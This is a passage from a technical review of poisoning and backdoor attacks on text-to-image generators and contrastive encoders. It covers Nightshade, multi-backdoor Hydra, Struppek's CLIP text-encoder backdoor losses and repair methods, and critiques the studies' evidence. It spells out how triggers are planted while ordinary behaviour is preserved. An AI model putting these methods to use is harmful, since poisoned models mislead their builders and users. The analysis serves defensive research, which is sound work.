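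Cleaning the data before training also helped little. Shan and colleagues tried discarding images with an unusually high training loss, and images that matched their captions poorly. Each filter caught 47% of the poisoned images and flagged 10% of the clean ones, and neither lowered the attack's success rate by more than 5%. Replacing all the captions with automatically generated ones lowered it by less than 6%, because the new captions often named the poisoned concept or a related one. The new captions could even make the spread worse, since a poisoned photograph recaptioned "a puppy on a lawn" would train the model directly on a poisoned example of "puppy".

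### Twenty memes and one photograph of a dog

When a training run contains no clean images, the damage reaches much further. In their attack, Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v2 only on 20 variants of one meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat" and repeated 40 times. Afterwards, prompts for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks also produced pictures resembling the meme.

The resemblance was strongest for dogs, weaker for aeroplanes and weakest for trucks. The clean model's pictures of these three rank in the same order by similarity to its pictures of cats. The two orders matched for each of four memes, and again when Wu and colleagues poisoned "dog" instead of "cat".

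This is weak evidence for a general rule because it rests on only four concepts. With one of them poisoned, the other three can be ordered in six ways, so the correct order would appear by chance one time in six. Repeating the test with other memes doesn't add much, since the concepts and their similarities stay the same.

There were also no unrelated control prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the effect on trucks came from spread and how much from general damage. The sharp rise in FID on everyday captions suggests considerable general damage. The wording may also explain part of the effect. Every training caption and test prompt began with "a photo of a", so the generator may have learned to connect the meme with that phrase. This can't be the only cause, because pictures for the everyday captions also got much worse, and few of those captions begin that way.

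To make the attack harder to notice, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with one ordinary photograph of a dog added to the 20 memes. The generator then drew normal dogs again. It also drew normal aeroplanes and trucks, even though the training data contained neither. For the meme that had done the most damage to ordinary prompts, FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4, compared with 40.4 for the clean model. For the other three memes, it was between 40.4 and 42.6. The cat prompt still produced the memes, with a slightly weaker resemblance.

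Pictures of a less similar concept gave no such protection. When Wu and colleagues added ten pictures of a cartoon car instead of the dog, the prompt for a dog still produced the meme. The generated pictures were 80% similar to the meme, compared with 81% for cats.

The linear encoder shows why it matters which clean example one picks. Let $c_{xy}$ be the cosine between concepts $x$ and $y$. Suppose training has to move "cat" by 1 while keeping a protected concept $p$ where it is. With the shortest update that achieves this, any other concept $x$ moves by

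$$\frac{c_{\text{cat},x}-c_{\text{cat},p}\,c_{p,x}}{1-c_{\text{cat},p}^2}$$

Suppose cats and dogs have a cosine of 0.8, and trucks have a cosine of 0.5 with both. Without protection, "dog" moves by 0.8 and "truck" by 0.5. Protecting "dog" reduces the movement of "truck" to 0.28, because trucks share with dogs most of what they share with cats. Protecting "truck" only reduces the movement of "dog" to 0.73. A real generator isn't linear, but Wu and colleagues' results show the same pattern.

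Clean training images may also explain why Nightshade left distant concepts unharmed while the memes affected even trucks. Shan and colleagues mixed their poison with 100,000 clean images, or perhaps 50,000, which would have kept most other concepts from changing. Memes also look much less like ordinary photographs than cat images do, so the generator may have had to change more to learn them.

### Hundreds of attacks on one generator

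Two poisoning attacks can work in the same generator at once. Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL so that prompts for "dog" produced cats and prompts for "fantasy art" produced impressionism. A prompt that mentioned both produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

Hundreds of attacks together, however, make the generator fail even on prompts that none of them targeted. Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random, added 100 poisoned samples for each, and tested the generator on 20,000 MS-COCO captions.

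| Poisoned concepts | SDXL: CLIP score | SDXL: FID | LD-CC: CLIP score | LD-CC: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not given | not given | 0.22 | 44.2 |

A model that outputs random noise has a CLIP score of 0.20 and an FID of 49.4, so SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts scores almost as badly as noise. At 100 samples per concept, that is 50,000 poisoned samples, a third of the update's training data, or half if the appendix's count of clean images is correct. In LD-CC, the same number of poisoned samples was about 5% of the data and did less harm.

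Overlapping neighbourhoods could account for part of the collapse. In the test by distance, about 70 out of 2,000 concepts were within a distance of 9 from the poisoned one. If an attacker poisons 250 concepts at random, a typical prompt will have about nine of them within that distance. Suppose each attack independently did as much damage as 100 samples did in that test, after again subtracting 5 points for the classifier's errors. About 65% of all concepts would then fail after 100 attacks, and 93% after 250. These estimates are rough because they take the average neighbourhood as typical and assume that attacks don't interfere with each other.

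With 500 to 1,000 poisoned concepts, SDXL produced something close to random noise. If the attacks didn't interfere with each other, it would have produced pictures of the wrong thing, such as a cat in place of a puppy.

Ding and colleagues attribute the noise to conflicting demands on the generator. They treat the text embeddings and the image embeddings as two graphs, and training the cross-attention layers as matching the points of one graph to those of the other. The captioned training images are examples of correct matches. Their measure, alignment difficulty, is how hard it is to find a matching that fits the examples, and they prove that it increases with the number of poisoned concepts.

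In clean data, "dog" and "husky" have similar embeddings and are paired with similar pictures, so a smooth mapping from text to images fits both. Suppose one attack pairs "dog" with cats, another pairs "husky" with bicycles and a third pairs "hound" with cakes. The generator must then produce very different pictures from nearly identical embeddings, while the clean images for all three words still train it to produce dogs. Ding and colleagues conjecture that beyond a certain difficulty no practical model can do this. The model may instead learn something like a weighted average of the conflicting images, which would not be a recognizable picture of anything.

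They prove only that the difficulty increases. To support the step from difficulty to noise, they rely on experiments with several datasets and types of generator, and they report that the results are consistent with it. They also found that plainly mislabelled images caused a collapse with fewer poisoned concepts than Nightshade's disguised images did. If the explanation is right, attacks that send neighbouring concepts to neighbouring targets, such as all dogs to cats, should do less general damage than the same number of attacks with random targets.

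*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of generators with many backdoors. According to the paper, one conflict arises when the training data ties the same word to incompatible pictures, and another when different poisoned words direct attention to the same regions of a picture, so that their contents get mixed up.

One test of how well attacks coexist had eight simulated attackers modify Stable Diffusion v1.5 one after the other, with 50 to 500 poisoned concepts in total. Nightshade was one of the methods compared. For ordinary prompts from LAION, people judged 100% of the clean model's pictures to be correct, compared with 83% with 50 poisoned concepts and 59% with 500. Each figure comes from about 100 pictures per model with one judge per picture, so differences of a few points mean little, but this drop is too large to be sampling error.

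FID, however, hardly changed, going from 18.7 for the clean model to 22.1 with 50 poisoned concepts and 21.6 with 500. Since FID doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, this suggests that the generator was still producing normal-looking pictures of the wrong things. Shan and colleagues saw FID rise to 47.4 with the same number of concepts in SDXL. Wang and colleagues' result therefore confirms that many attacks together harm the output for ordinary prompts, but not that the pictures turn into noise.

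Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't simply repeat the original, though. With 50 concepts, the attack succeeded 82% of the time while 83% of ordinary pictures were correct. The same prompts can't give both results, so they may have added triggers to Nightshade, which normally has none. Some of their figures also look doubtful, because they list identical values on three datasets for EvilEdit, an attack that rewrites the cross-attention matrices directly.

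With 500 poisoned concepts, their own method, Hydra, kept 97% of ordinary pictures correct on the LAION prompts, and its attack succeeded in 98% of cases. Hydra gives each concept a trigger chosen to interfere little with the others. It also trains on clean images with the trigger in the caption, so that the trigger doesn't take effect everywhere. A generator can therefore learn 500 false associations without collapsing if something in the prompt indicates when each one applies. This fits the idea that the damage comes from conflict rather than from the number of associations. However, Hydra also trains the text encoder, which gives the generator more freedom to separate the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

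### Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 3.5

SDXL dates from 2023, and later generators have a different architecture. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared their own attack with Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a transformer instead of a U-Net. They wanted certain phrases to add an extra feature to the picture, such as strawberries for "fruit" or a bald head for "CEO". Depending on the phrase, the feature appeared in 52% to 94% of the poisoned generator's pictures, compared with 0% to 9% of the clean one's. For poisoned SDXL, the range was 44% to 91%.

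So the attack still works on the newer architecture. This comparison doesn't measure how far the attack spreads there, because it counts only pictures for prompts that contain the chosen phrase. If a generator that adds strawberries to every picture of "fruit" also added them to pictures of "dessert", that wouldn't appear in the figures.

Newer generators may also recover more easily. Many go through a final stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards pictures that people are likely to prefer. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker, then put it through a clean version of this stage with varied prompts about jokers. The poison's effect gradually weakened. Nightshade had survived 200,000 clean images in Stable Diffusion V2, but few of those would have shown the poisoned concept, whereas all of Duan and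 colleagues' prompts were about jokers. A company that doesn't know which concept is poisoned can't choose its prompts that way, although prompts about related concepts might also help if the repair spreads as it did from one dog to aeroplanes and trucks.

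## Backdoored text encoders: changes when the trigger is absent

Most or all of the damage in Nightshade may lie in the denoiser, whereas Struppek and colleagues backdoored Stable Diffusion by retraining only the text encoder. Their backdoor is meant to have no effect unless the prompt contains the trigger. If a prompt without the trigger produces a different image after the retraining, its embedding must have changed.

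### Two goals in one training run

The attack starts with two copies of CLIP's text encoder. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen, and training changes only the other, the student. A caption containing the trigger should get the embedding that the teacher gives to a text of the attacker's choice. A caption without the trigger should keep its old embedding. Each goal has its own loss:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\text{average over } v \text{ of } d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

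$$L_{\text{utility}}=\text{average over } w \text{ of } d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big)$$

$E$ is the teacher, $\tilde E$ is the student, $v\oplus t$ is a caption containing the trigger, and $y_t$ is the text whose meaning that caption should take on. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity. Training minimises $L_{\text{utility}}+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ weights the backdoor loss and is usually 0.1.

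Struppek and colleagues describe two versions. In a target-prompt attack, $y_t$ is always the same text, such as "a white teapot", and the rest of the user's prompt no longer matters. In a target-attribute attack, $y_t$ is the caption with an attribute, such as "black and white photo", in place of the word containing the trigger. This changes the picture's look but keeps most of its content.

Neither loss specifically addresses prompts such as "a grayscale photo of a cat". The student trains on such a prompt only if one happens to be among the ordinary captions $w$. With the paper's settings, a target-attribute attack uses about 25,600 ordinary captions. If one in a thousand asked for a black-and-white picture, only about 26 would help preserve that style.

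Some protection is essential, as Struppek and colleagues found when they varied $\beta$ for target-prompt backdoors and then dropped the utility loss altogether.

| Training | Cosine with clean embeddings | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean encoder) | 1.00 | 69.8% | 17.1 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 69.2% | 17.5 |
| β = 1 | 0.98 | 69.0% | 16.9 |
| β = 5 | 0.90 | 65.8% | 16.4 |
| β = 10 | 0.40 | 8.8% | 140.9 |
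| backdoor loss only | 0.27 | 2.2% | 155.5 |

An encoder trained with only the backdoor loss becomes useless for ordinary captions. Nothing in the training teaches it to treat captions without the trigger differently, so the embeddings of nearly all of them change. Adding the utility loss keeps those embeddings from changing much, though it may work less well for prompts unlike any of its examples.

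At β = 5, FID is better than with the clean encoder, even though accuracy has fallen by four percentage points and the embeddings have visibly changed direction. Someone checking only FID would conclude that the backdoor had improved the generator.

### Drift and pictures without the trigger

Chen and Zhu planted target-attribute backdoors in the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The targets were black-and-white pictures, blurry pictures and dogs. They then compared neighbours of the target with controls, using prompts without the trigger.

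| Target | Neighbours' drift divided by controls' drift | The same as a ratio of angles | Test on CLIP-score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| black and white | 9.43 | about 3.1 | t = −3.61, p < 0.001 |
| blur | 3.17 | about 1.8 | not reported |
| dog | 1.50 | about 1.2 | t = 0.21, p = 0.83 |

The first column uses average Semantic Drift Scores. For a small angle, the score is about half the angle's square, so the square root of the ratio between two scores is roughly the ratio between their angles. By this estimate, the embeddings of black-and-white prompts rotated about three times as far as those of the controls.

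The ratio also has a very small denominator, since the controls hardly moved. If their average score were 0.002, the black-and-white prompts would average about 0.019, an angle of 11 degrees. If it were 0.0002, the same ratio would mean an angle of only 3.5 degrees. The ratios rank the groups but don't show whether the changes would affect the denoiser.

Most of the black-and-white prompts moved moderately, but a few moved very far, and Chen and Zhu regard these as the most serious failures. Prompts containing the trigger moved furthest of all, as intended.

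The pictures changed too. A prompt for a black-and-white photo of a cat produced a colour picture, and prompts for a woman reading a book in various black-and-white styles produced coloured or cartoon-like ones. In the larger test, CLIP scores fell by up to 0.10, about a third of a typical clean score of 0.30. With 120 prompts per group and standard deviations between 0.015 and 0.04, a $t$ of −3.61 corresponds to an average gap of 0.007 to 0.019. Most black-and-white prompts therefore lost much less than a third.

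Chen and Zhu contrast the fall of 0.10 with a drop from about 0.30 to 0.28, which they attribute to Struppek and colleagues. That comparison is doubtful because the picture-prompt similarities that Struppek and colleagues report are for prompts with the trigger, scored against the attacker's target. These scores measure how well the backdoor works, so a high score is not evidence about ordinary prompts.

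For the dog backdoor, the average change in CLIP score was almost the same for neighbours and controls. This null result is fairly informative because the quantiles Chen and Zhu report suggest a standard deviation of about 0.016 in both groups, so an extra average loss of 0.01 among neighbours would have been nearly five times its random error.

They nevertheless argue that the dog backdoor causes severe failures for a few prompts, and compare the worst-affected prompts in each group:

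| Quantile | Dog-related prompts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 |
| 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 |
| 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 |

A 5% quantile of −0.0261 means that 5% of the prompts lost at least 0.0261. With 120 prompts, this is roughly the sixth-worst result, and its random error of about 0.003 is as large as the gap between the groups. The 1% quantile depends on only the one or two worst prompts, and the controls did slightly worse on it. This is too little evidence to show that dog prompts are especially weak. The bad results in both groups could come from ordinary variation between two generated pictures.

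### How a small change near the target could grow

To explain the drift, Chen and Zhu look at how it varies from one prompt to the next. As before, the drift of a prompt $x$ is $\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. Now take a prompt $x_0$ close to the target, called the anchor, and let $x$ be a neighbour whose input differs slightly. If the drift varies smoothly, then

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J_\Delta(x_0)\,(x-x_0)$$

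The first term is the anchor's own drift, which the neighbour shares. The second is the extra drift caused by the difference $x-x_0$ between the two inputs. $J_\Delta$ is the backdoored encoder's Jacobian, or table of rates of change, minus the clean encoder's. These rates are with respect to the input, whereas those in the account of gradient descent were with respect to the weights.

Suppose that inputs and outputs are single numbers and the clean encoder returns its input unchanged. After the attack, the anchor at 2 maps to 2.01, and the encoder's slope there has risen from 1 to 1.5. A neighbour at 2.2 now maps to 2.01 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.31, so it has drifted by 0.11, eleven times as far as the anchor. Of that 0.11, 0.01 is the anchor's drift and 0.10 comes from the change in slope.

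Chen and Zhu think something similar happens around "black and white photo". The backdoor loss moves the embeddings of captions with the trigger towards the target, while the utility loss keeps the target nearly fixed. The embeddings around the target must then shift to make room for those captions, so the second term dominates.

The last step doesn't follow, because embeddings don't take up room. An encoder can give a triggered caption the same embedding as "a black and white photo of a boat" without moving any others. Shared weights, however, could force nearby embeddings to move. As training proceeds, the student's later layers come to represent triggered captions like black-and-white prompts, so further updates to those layers should affect real black-and-white prompts too. This would explain why drift concentrates around the target, though Chen and Zhu didn't measure the overlap between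 the two kinds of prompt.

The utility loss could add to the effect. In the linear encoder, protecting "puppy" made "hound" move more. Similarly, protecting a few black-and-white captions could increase the damage to others that aren't among the training captions.

### Local sensitivity and shared directions

Two measurements probe this picture. The first is local sensitivity, the difference in drift between an anchor and its neighbours relative to their original distance:

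$$g(x_0)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\|\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\|}{\|f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\|+\varepsilon}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the neighbours, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large $g$ means that prompts that were once close have drifted very differently.

The second asks whether these differences point in many directions or only a few. Chen and Zhu put each difference $\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)$ in one row of a matrix and compute the matrix's singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, which give the amount of variation along each of its main directions. The share that the top two explain is

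$$\mathrm{EVR@2}=\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

A value near 1 means that the differences lie almost entirely in a plane, which makes the change low-rank.

Take an anchor with a drift of (1, 0, 0) and three neighbours, each originally 5 units away from it.

| Neighbour | Drift | Difference from the anchor's drift | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 3.16 |
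| B | (4, −1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) | 3.16 |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Dividing each length by 5 and averaging gives $g$ = 0.49. The three columns of differences happen to be at right angles, so the squared singular values are the columns' sums of squares, which are 18, 2 and 1. EVR@2 is therefore 20/21, or 95%. If the differences had been (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), $g$ would have been 0.2 and EVR@2 would have been 67%.

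Neither measurement captures movement that the whole neighbourhood shares. If A, B and C had all drifted by (4, 0, 0) along with the anchor, $g$ would be 0 and EVR@2 would be undefined, however bad the pictures became. The average drift therefore captures a different kind of damage from these two measurements.

For the black-and-white backdoor, Chen and Zhu found that both $g$ and EVR@2 tended to be higher around black-and-white anchors than around controls. In a plot of each prompt's drift along the two main directions, the controls formed a tight group, while the black-and-white prompts spread out in several clumps. Inside the encoder, a few directions accounted for most of the change in black-and-white prompts at layer after layer. For the dog backdoor, the change in dog-related prompts was less concentrated and less consistent between layers.

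Some of this pattern may come from the lists of prompts. To get neighbours for a black-and-white anchor, Chen and Zhu keep the subject and swap the descriptor, sometimes adding a suffix such as "cinematic lighting". The six descriptors are near-synonyms, and some differ only in hyphenation or in using "image" instead of "photo". The control descriptors, which include "portrait photo", "close-up photo" and "studio photo", are more varied. When prompts differ less in meaning, their drift has fewer directions in which to vary, which would raise EVR@2 even if the attack had done nothing special. Near-synonyms probably also start closer together, which makes the denominator of $g$ smaller. The clumps in the plot could also be little more than groups of prompts that share a descriptor.

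Measuring $g$ and EVR@2 on the same prompts after harmless fine-tuning would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the prompt lists. If both values were just as high after harmless fine-tuning, the black-and-white prompts or fine-tuning in general would be enough to explain them without the backdoor.

### Why a style may be more exposed than an object

Chen and Zhu suggest that an encoder represents a style as a direction shared by many prompts. For example, the embeddings of "a grayscale photo of a cat" and "a grayscale photo of a bridge" both have to make the denoiser leave out colour. A backdoor that disturbs this shared direction can affect every subject. They suggest that an object such as a dog occupies a compact region, so damage there would affect fewer prompts.

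This argument is incomplete, because dogs also appear in many different prompts. A prompt can ask for a dog in a watercolour, in a close-up or on a beach, just as it can ask for a black-and-white photo of anything. One possible difference is how the denoiser uses the prompt. It can draw a dog mostly from the embedding of one word, used at the locations where the dog is forming. A style affects the whole picture, so it may depend on information spread over many tokens, and small errors in many of them could add up.

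Shan and colleagues give a similar reason for why their simple mislabelling attack corrupted styles more easily than objects. They say this is probably because a style fills the entire image, while an object takes up only part of it. Both studies found that styles are vulnerable, but neither confirms the other's result, because Shan and colleagues measured how easily the poisoned concept itself is corrupted, while Chen and Zhu measured damage around the target.

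Another possible explanation is that the captions used in the utility loss may mention dogs and puppies more often than grayscale or monochrome pictures. Dog prompts would then drift less because training did more to preserve their embeddings, and prompts for a rare object might drift as much as prompts for a style. Counting the relevant captions in the training data would be an easy first check.

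The scoring may also make the attack look less damaging for dogs than for black-and-white pictures. A colour picture plainly contradicts a prompt for a black-and-white one, but the CLIP score may hardly change if the attack makes a husky look a little more like a Labrador.

The comparison covers only two styles and one object, so it is weak evidence. The drift ratio for black and white is three times that for blur, a larger gap than the one between blur and dogs. Some of the apparent difference between styles and objects could therefore be a difference between individual concepts.

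### How firm the black-and-white result is

The t-test for black-and-white pictures doesn't account for similarity between prompts. If prompts with the same subject had a correlation of 0.5, the correction described earlier would change $t$ from −3.61 to about −1.9, with a p-value of about 0.06. The result would stop being significant at the usual 5% level at a correlation of roughly 0.45.

Prompts also form clusters of 20 that share a descriptor. If the encoder had become worse at representing only "monochrome", all 20 monochrome prompts might fail together, and the t-test would count them as 20 independent failures. Even a correlation of 0.2 within these clusters would shrink $t$ to about −1.6.

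The true correlations could be smaller. The two groups also use the same subjects, so comparing each subject with itself across the groups might make the result stronger. Chen and Zhu say the shift was consistent across random seeds, but they don't specify whether those seeds produced new encoders or only new pictures from one backdoored encoder.

The harmless fine-tuning run doesn't show whether the backdoor caused the damage, because Chen and Zhu tested it only on general prompts. Its CLIP scores on those prompts stayed near those of the clean encoder, but black-and-white prompts could be fragile under any fine-tuning.

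Even if the backdoor causes the damage, the geometric account needs separate evidence. Drift near the target doesn't confirm that account, because the Taylor formula holds approximately for any smooth change, harmful or not. The formula also requires the two inputs to be close, but swapping "grayscale photo" for "monochrome image" replaces whole tokens. Chen and Zhu don't check how well the formula predicts the drift after such a swap.

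Their account makes one distinctive prediction, that the target itself should move less than its neighbours. They report this pattern for an image encoder, but for the text encoder they pool "black and white photo" with the other five descriptors. Their main example of a failure fits the prediction poorly, because the prompt that produces a colour picture, "a black and white photo of a cat", contains the target phrase. Separate results for each descriptor would show whether the target phrase is better preserved than "grayscale" or "monochrome".

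Chen and Zhu observe the low-rank pattern in the embeddings but don't show that it ruins the pictures. The denoiser may almost ignore the directions in which the embeddings moved most. One could test this by cancelling the drift along the top two directions before passing the embedding to the denoiser. If the pictures became black and white again, and cancelling an equally large part of the remaining drift had no such effect, the low-rank change would be a likely cause of the damage.

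### Cat prompts after poisoning "dog"

Chen and Zhu also reproduced Nightshade, using "dog" as the poisoned concept and "cat" as the target. Dog prompts drifted most, followed by cat prompts and then controls. CLIP scores fell for cat prompts as well, though they report no significance test for this comparison.

Pictures of cats were paired with captions about dogs, and prompts about cats got worse even though nobody had corrupted the meaning of "cat". This could be damage spreading around the target concept, "cat", which is a separate effect from the damage that Shan and colleagues found in neighbours of the poisoned concept, here "dog".

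The result is hard to interpret because "cat" is both the target and a neighbour of "dog". Cat prompts might have drifted because cats were the target or because the poison moved everything close to "dog". The attack is meant to use a target unrelated to the poisoned concept, although the illustrations in the Nightshade paper use a dog and a cat. Turning dogs into bicycles would separate the two explanations, because damage to "bicycle" and "scooter" would have to come from being near the target, and damage to "cat" from being near "dog".

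Chen and Zhu's reproduction also used a different method from Nightshade. They trained on 100 openly mislabelled samples made from a collection of pet photographs, whereas Nightshade uses disguised images. They measured drift in the text embeddings, so they must have trained the text encoder, which Ding and colleagues describe as frozen in this kind of attack. The result is therefore better evidence of how mislabelled data affects a trainable text encoder than of Nightshade's effects.

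### Removing a trigger and repairing an encoder

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method for disabling a backdoor's trigger. The method first identifies suspicious prompts by their cross-attention maps, because a trigger makes the maps of the other words look alike. It then finds the trigger by repeatedly cutting the prompt in half and keeping the half that still produces the suspicious picture. Finally, it edits the model to give the trigger the same representation as an empty prompt.

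For the last step, Wang and colleagues tried two existing editing methods on 16 triggers. Refact edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention layers. Eight of the triggers had been planted in text encoders with Struppek and colleagues' attack, and the other eight in denoisers.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Similarity to normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 0.52 |
| UCE | 20% | 0.53 |
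| Refact | 1% | 0.85 |

The second column compares each picture with one for the same prompt without the trigger. For all eight backdoored text encoders, UCE reduced the attack success rate to 0, but the similarity stayed between 0.47 and 0.58. The models had stopped producing the attacker's picture but still didn't produce the right one. A repair can therefore fail despite a low attack success rate, even on prompts that contain the trigger.

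Chen and Zhu argue that such repairs also leave the drift untouched. An edit that neutralises the trigger has no reason to change prompts without it, so for those prompts one would expect

$$f_{\text{mit}}(x)\approx f_{\text{bd}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{mit}}$ is the encoder after the repair. "A grayscale photo of a cat" would keep its damaged embedding. They say that this "typically" holds and give no measurements. Wang and colleagues can't fill the gap, because every prompt in their repair test contained a trigger.

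UCE doesn't alter the text encoder, so every embedding stays as the attack left it and doesn't need to be measured. The edited cross-attention layers might still change the generated images. Refact's effect is less predictable because it changes the encoder's weights. It could move the embeddings of black-and-white prompts back towards their original positions, move them further away or leave them unchanged. Measuring the drift and CLIP scores of the 120 prompts before and after the edit would show which happens.

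The argument is stronger against a repair that uses the backdoored model as its own reference. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to treat a prompt with the trigger as it already treats the same prompt without it. The defender needs no clean copy of the model, but the method assumes that the attack left behaviour on prompts without the trigger intact. If "a grayscale photo of a cat" already produces a colour picture without the trigger, the repaired model will learn to produce one with the trigger too.

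Aravindan and colleagues tested this on backdoors in the denoiser, one of which turned pictures black and white. People judged the style removed in 93 of 100 prompts containing the trigger. A repair that left the generator unable to make any black-and-white picture would also have scored well on this test. The other measurement, an automatic rating of image quality, doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Chen and Zhu limit their claims to encoders, so their work doesn't establish whether backdoors in the denoiser cause the same spread.

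Their own, untested proposal is to realign the damaged encoder with a clean one over a diverse set of prompts, while explicitly keeping prompts with similar meanings close together. The realignment closely resembles the utility loss that Struppek and colleagues used during the attack, which also pulls the student towards a clean teacher, so its success would depend on which prompts are used. Another 25,600 general captions might leave black-and-white prompts as poorly covered as before, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell which styles or objects to add.

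Realignment on ordinary prompts might also leave the trigger working, because the backdoor was built to coexist with that kind of training. A defender who has the clean encoder can often restore it instead, which removes both the trigger and the drift. Realignment makes more sense when someone has since fine-tuned the encoder for a useful purpose and wants to keep those changes. But the clean encoder lacks them, so realigning towards it could undo them along with the damage.

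## Image encoders trained by contrastive learning

Struppek and colleagues control how their text encoder trains, and they include a loss that keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions in place. An attacker who poisons an image encoder's training data usually has no such control. The attacker adds a few hundred pictures to a large collection, and the victim's contrastive training creates the backdoor. Only the clean pictures in the collection keep unrelated embeddings where they should be.

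### How a poisoned pair can move other images

Many image encoders learn from pictures without captions. The trainer makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by random cropping, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings and other pictures different ones. For one copy $x$, its partner $x^+$ and the other pictures $x_k$, a common choice of loss is InfoNCE:

$$L(x)=-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_k)/\tau}}$$

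The embeddings have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is small, and lowering it gives the most similar pictures more weight in the sum. CLIP uses the same loss but pairs images with captions.

A poisoned pair joins an image containing the trigger to something from the target class. Suppose $x$ is a photo of a panda with a coloured patch on it, and its partner $x^+$ is a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. If the embeddings could move freely, one training step would change them by

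$$\Delta f(x)=\frac{\eta}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_+)f(x^+)-\sum_k p_k f(x_k)\Big],\qquad \Delta f(x_k)=-\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,p_k f(x)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_k$ are each picture's share of the denominator. The step pulls the triggered panda towards the lorikeet. It also pushes every other picture away from the panda, in proportion to $p_k$.

Once the triggered panda is close to the lorikeets, it is also closer to other birds than to trucks. Suppose its cosine is 0.7 with a finch and 0.1 with a truck, and the temperature is 0.2. The denominator of the contrastive loss then pushes the finch away from the panda about 20 times as strongly as it pushes the truck ($e^{(0.7-0.1)/0.2} \approx 20$). This repulsion can therefore affect the target's neighbours most, even though the poison contains no finches.

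Shared weights can also move neighbouring concepts, although the loss has no term for this effect. Training brings the triggered panda closer to the lorikeets by changing weights that also process finches. These changes could move finches towards the lorikeets, while repulsion moves them away from the triggered images and so away from the lorikeets. Training on clean pictures of finches counteracts both effects.

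Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that CLIP training can fit a poisoned pair by moving the image's embedding, the target caption's, or both. They wanted to change the image encoder, so they used many different captions for the target, expecting it to be easier for training to move the image's embedding than those of all the captions. If any caption embeddings did move, the embeddings of captions for similar objects could move too.

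### Triggered images and the target class

Carlini and Terzis say they were the first to study such attacks on models that learn from both images and text. They trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned images, 300 of them poisoned. Adding a patch that covered less than 1% of an image then caused the model to put it in the target class about half the time. The embeddings of two patched images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images, so the patch removed much of the difference between the embeddings of, for example, a panda and a truck. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that these backdoors change the geometry of the embeddings, not only a classifier's decision boundaries.

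None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images. But Carlini and Terzis didn't test classes related to the target, and an average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes could hide damage to a few of them.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, looked more closely at where the poisoned images end up. They compared encoders trained by contrastive learning with ordinary classifiers trained on labels, poisoning 1% of the data for each. They then took 1,000 clean images of the target class and found their nearest neighbours in a pool of 800 images from every class and 800 poisoned images. The entanglement ratio is the share of those neighbours that come from a given group.

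In the ordinary classifiers, the ratio for poisoned images was about the same as for any class other than the target, but in the contrastive encoders it was much higher. With the training method MoCo on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, and roughly the same share were clean images of the target class.

A clean encoder might also give a high ratio, because the poisoned images were pictures of the target class with a trigger added. The contrast with the ordinary classifiers is harder to explain this way, since most of the attacks on them also used pictures of the target class.

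Li and colleagues plot the ratio for every class, including some related to the target. In CIFAR-10, where the target was aeroplanes, the plot includes birds and ships. However, the plots cover only attacked encoders. Birds may be close to aeroplanes without any attack, so a test for spread would have to compare the ratio for birds in an attacked encoder with the ratio in a clean one.

Other experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor and the target class depend on the same parts of the network. When they built classifiers on successively later layers of a poisoned encoder, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and attack success from 15.2% to 86.4%. They also tried to remove the backdoor by deleting neurons that clean images rarely activate. In an ordinary classifier, deleting about 240 neurons removed the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In a contrastive encoder,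 accuracy and attack success fell together, and they had to delete almost all the neurons to remove the backdoor.

Strengthening the trigger helped the contrastive attack up to a point, then weakened it. Li and colleagues explain that the poisoned images must still look enough like the target class for training to connect the trigger with it. If the encoder uses the same features for the trigger and the target class, the embeddings of clean images that share those features could change too, but this experiment didn't test whether they do.

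### Noisy Alignment

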